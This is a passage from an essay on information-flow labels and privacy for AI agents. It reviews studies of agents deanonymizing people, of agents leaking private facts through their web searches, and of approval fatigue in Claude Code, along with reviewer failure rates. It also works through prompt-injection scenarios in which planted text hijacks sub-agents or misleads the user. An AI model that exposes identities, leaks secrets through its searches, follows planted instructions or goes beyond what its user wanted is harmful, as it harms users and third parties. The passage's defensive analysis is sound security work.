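At a threshold where 99% of its answers were right, this method linked 45.1% of Hacker News accounts to the correct LinkedIn profile. An older method without language models linked 0.1%. Searching alone linked 4.4%, so most of the gain came from the comparison in the third stage.

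In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tested how much of this ability came from web search. To know who each subject was, they had a model write 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. They removed direct identifiers and hid the Reddit pages from the agents' search results. The five best of 15 model configurations each identified 47% to 48% of the people. Three open-weight models identified 15% to 28% without searching, using what they had learned in training. Blocking web access would therefore reduce the risk but not eliminate it.

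These people had also chosen to be publicly known. Wen and Li examined 1,250 real interviews from Anthropic's collection and verified matches for only 43, or 3.4%. They could not tell how many matches they had missed, but the figure is a useful corrective to the higher ones.

Noninterference does not prevent an agent from revealing a person's identity that it inferred from public data. It requires only that the agent's observable output stay the same when a secret changes and the public data do not. If the public data already determine who the person is, that secret cannot change while the data stay the same, so there is nothing to compare. An agent can therefore keep all of its user's secrets and still expose someone else's.

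Wen and Li also tested defences. They hid the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of interviews that at least one model had identified. At least one model still identified 85.3% of the interviews. Telling the models to protect privacy worked better, reducing average accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the replies that withheld the name, the agent had already described the person to a search company and found the name in the results.

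### Searches as disclosures

An agent limited to public information still sends its searches and page requests to outsiders. Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) measured how much an observer could learn from searches alone in *MosaicLeaks*. They wrote 1,001 research tasks, most of which required both private company documents and the public web. The answer to one question became part of the next. For example, an agent might find in a private document that a shop's online traffic grew by 15%, then need to search the web for a year in which another figure was also 15%.

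A second language model acted as the observer. It saw the agent's web searches in order, but not the company's private documents or the agent's reasoning or answers. It tried to answer questions about the documents and make true claims about them. The researchers counted a task as leaking if any of the observer's answers or claims was at least partly right.

They tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, with and without extra training:

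| Version of the agent | Tasks fully solved | Tasks that leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.7% | 34.0% |
| Trained only to solve the tasks | 59.3% | 51.8% |
| Trained to solve the tasks and protect privacy | 58.1% | 6.5% |

The agent trained only for success searched more, which gave the observer more evidence. The privacy-trained agent also searched more than the original, but it named the company in 16.8% of its searches instead of 42.9%. Telling the original model to be careful reduced leaks to 25.5%. On a smaller set of tasks, a stronger observer, Claude Opus 4.7, found more leaks in all three versions, with a rate of 14.3% for the privacy-trained one.

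These agents could read private files, so they were not public-only. The experiment shows how much private information leaks through searches once a private fact is in the context, and that fact can come from Jane's request as well as from a file. The observer had the advantage of seeing every search from one task, with no other user's searches mixed in. A search company may see the same thing if the agent uses a single account.

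Searches can also identify the person who made them. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset* (2026) describes how AOL released about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people in 2006, replacing their account names with code numbers. Journalists identified one woman from her searches.

The European Commission has proposed ways to anonymise Google search data under the Digital Markets Act. It argued that limiting the length of each search would leave little room for both an identity and a confidential fact. *Anonymous in Name Only* (2026) disputes this. It used simple patterns to extract thousands of searches that people had made about themselves, and found that many searches containing an Irish postcode also mentioned a destination or a personal interest.

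Jane's session can therefore contain only public papers and still reveal her project. One search about ceramic separators is unremarkable, but the search company might work out what she is building from a week of searches about separators, a supplier and a particular operating temperature. Each search is labelled public because the system labelled her request public. OpenAI partly addresses this by detecting when a search or page visit would transmit something from the conversation. It then either blocks the request or shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation, which makes the user responsible for the decision.

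### The person in the public session

Like a Secret user who logs in as an Unclassified subject, Jane can open a public-only session with her assistant. She types three paragraphs about the battery from memory and asks the assistant to improve the wording and post them on a forum. The assistant treats her request as public and posts the text. The information has travelled like this:

design document → Jane → public session → forum

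The labels restrict any program that reads the document and what the public session can read, but they do not restrict Jane, whom the classical model trusts. Applying this reasoning to an AI session is an inference, but nothing about the assistant changes it.

Some classical rules do restrict people. Sandhu describes the Chinese Wall policy, which Brewer and Nash identified in consulting firms. A consultant who has read one bank's confidential files may not read a competing bank's, because the first bank's secrets could influence the advice given to the second. In Sandhu's version, the consultant has a clearance that, like Weissman's high-water mark, rises as they read each company's files and never falls. A new consultant's clearance starts empty unless they have seen company information elsewhere, in which case it should reflect that. Each consultant may have only one account, because a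 second account's clearance would also start empty.

Even this policy controls only what the consultant may read next. The consultant can open a session with a lower label, including a public one, and type anything into it. A stricter system could stop people from writing anything less restricted than what they have read. But then Jane could never send a public email after opening the design document, and soon hardly anyone at her company could write to a customer.

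### Whether an agent is more like a person or a program

People are exempt from the writing rule, so it matters whether an agent deserves the same exemption. It resembles a person in some ways and an infected program in others:

| | Cleared person | Program with a Trojan horse | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges what is appropriate to reveal | Yes | No | Yes, with mistakes |
| Can come under someone else's control | Through deception, bribery or threats | Yes, through its code | Yes, through text it reads |
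| Can be made to forget a secret | No | Yes, if it keeps nothing between runs | Yes, if nothing survives a restart |
| Risks punishment for a leak | Yes | No | No, though its user or developer may |

The column on AI agents is an inference from how they work. The best argument for giving an agent the exemption is its judgement, which is improving. Zhou and colleagues found that, without any label checks, four recent models resisted all 105 ordinary attacks in the Slack part of AgentDojo.

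The researchers then tested what would happen if an attack did fool a model. Whenever a sub-agent, a helper that the main agent starts for part of a task, read planted text, they replaced its task with the attacker's instructions. Up to 42% of the 735 attacks on each model succeeded without label checks, and none succeeded with them. The checks also stopped agents from finishing some tasks, and the agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 completed 351 with them and 523 without. Still, a model that usually has excellent judgement can do as much damage as a Trojan horse if an attack gets past it.

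The exemption for people relied on background checks and the threat of punishment as well as on judgement, and an agent has no career or freedom to lose. Its failures may also be more correlated than people's. Text that takes over one copy of a model may well take over others that read it, whereas deceiving Jane does not also deceive Omar. These are reasons to treat an agent as a subject, with a label that limits what it may write, even if its judgement becomes better than Jane's.

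### When a restarted agent is public again

An agent has one advantage over a person. Jane can't unlearn the design, but her assistant can start again with an empty context. Its label at the start of the new session is the join of everything it begins with:

ℓ(start) = ℓ(instructions) ⊔ ℓ(memory) ⊔ ℓ(request)

The label then rises with each file or result the agent reads. It is "everyone" only if everyone may read every part. Under Denning's rules, a restarted agent is therefore public only if all of these conditions hold:

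- **Instructions.** The system prompt, tool descriptions and any saved preferences contain nothing from private work.
- **Memory.** The agent has no notes from private sessions and no summary of them. Shortening a long conversation, as Codex does, is not a restart.
- **Files and services.** The agent cannot read labelled material, including drafts that an earlier session left on the disk or in an online account. In FLOWSH, a saved file passes its label on to a new conversation. Without stored labels, the system would have to assume a strict label for such files, which could lead to needless requests for approval.
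- **Request.** Whoever writes the new task does not draw on private material. If the old session writes it, the task takes the old session's label.
- **The model itself.** Nobody has trained the model on the private sessions. Otherwise, some of the material may survive in the model after every file and note has gone.

The file condition draws on Kim and colleagues, but the full list is inferred from the join. Sandhu's rule for new consultants follows the same principle, since a new account doesn't erase what someone has already learned from the files.

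These are some ways Jane might start a new session after working on the design document:

| How the session starts | Label the system should use | Is the agent public? |
|---|---|---|
| Memory off, no access to her files, and a request for this month's most cited battery papers | everyone | Yes |
| The same request, with a saved note about the comparison in memory | {Jane, Omar} | No |
| The same request, with memory off but access to the folder containing the comparison | everyone, until the agent opens the comparison | Only until then |
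| A request that the previous session wrote | {Jane, Omar} | No |
| A request in which Jane paraphrases the design | {Jane, Omar} | No, but a system that treats requests as public will not detect this |

Keeping the main session public from the start may be easier than cleaning it afterwards. Zhou and colleagues do this with LIO's sealed results. Jane could send a sub-agent to make the comparison while the main session stayed public and continued searching. The reverse does not work, because if the main agent had already read the design, any task it wrote for a "public" sub-agent would carry the design's label.

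In the table's last case, restarting removes the design from the assistant's context, but Jane puts it back. Even her choice of an innocent topic may depend on what she knows. A system that enforced noninterference strictly would have to bar her from every public session, so a practical system has to trust her to decide what to release.

### How carefully people approve requests

Many agents also rely on their users to approve or reject proposed actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users of Claude Code, its programming agent, accepted 93% of permission requests. Anthropic describes an "approval fatigue" in which people stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the acceptance rate at 97%.

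A high approval rate does not prove people are careless. If 97 out of 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve those 97. To find out whether people notice the harmful ones, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect.

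Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused a dangerous command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic reviewer, a language model that checks each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic also published the result while making the automatic reviewer its default. But users' settings suggest that they also have little interest in reviewing commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed them or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

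The automatic reviewer can also fail. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it let through 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

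Neither the study nor the approval rates measured whether people recognise a confidential sentence in an outgoing message. That could be easier than judging a shell command, since Jane knows her own design, or harder, since a paraphrase may look harmless. Her attention to the request will also depend on how many came before it.

### When someone misleads the user

An attacker who can't make an agent release a secret can target its user instead. Narisetty and colleagues identify three ways to do this. The user may paste the attacker's text into a request, which gives the text a trusted label. The user may approve an action because the attacker has made it look reasonable. The agent's reply may also present planted text as advice to the user, and checks on the agent's actions do not cover that advice.

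Suppose the hidden line in one of Jane's papers no longer tells the assistant to email the design. It tells the assistant to inform Jane that the paper's authors will share their unpublished data with anyone who completes a form describing their own work. These steps follow:

1. The assistant reads the paper and the design document. Its context label becomes (untrusted, {Jane, Omar}).
2. It gives Jane the comparison, along with the advice about the form. The confidentiality check allows this because Jane may read the design.
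3. Jane opens the form in her own browser and describes the battery.
4. The attacker reads her answer.

The assistant never sent the attacker anything. If it had tried to complete the form itself, the confidentiality check would have stopped it. This example is inferred, but each step uses an opening that Narisetty and colleagues describe.

The integrity label marks the reply as untrusted, so the application could warn Jane that the advice may come from a stranger. But she would soon ignore the warning if it appeared on every answer based on the web. Her company could also have the browser block text copied from the design document, but she could still retype it.

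### Why trust people anyway

Someone has to be able to release information, or Jane's company could never publish a paper, apply for a patent or answer a supplier's question. Jane also knows things the labels do not record, such as whether the supplier has signed a confidentiality agreement.

Restricting her public sessions would do little to stop her if she were dishonest, because she could still telephone a competitor or describe the battery over dinner. The restriction would mostly get in the way of her job. An agent is different because the company can route all of its tool calls through one monitor, which can block forbidden messages on every channel it covers.

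A person also leaks information more slowly than software can. Jane might give away one design, while a hijacked assistant with her permissions could, within minutes, copy every file she can open. If she releases something improperly, her employer can also question her, discipline her or take her to court.

This supports letting people make decisions, but not asking them to make hundreds a day. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They probably rejected some plans over quality rather than safety, but the rejections at least show that people were reading the plans. A system that used labels to clear harmless actions could ask people only about real disclosures. A useful question for Jane would include the exact text, its source document and its recipient, along with a warning that the request to send it may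 have originated in a stranger's paper.
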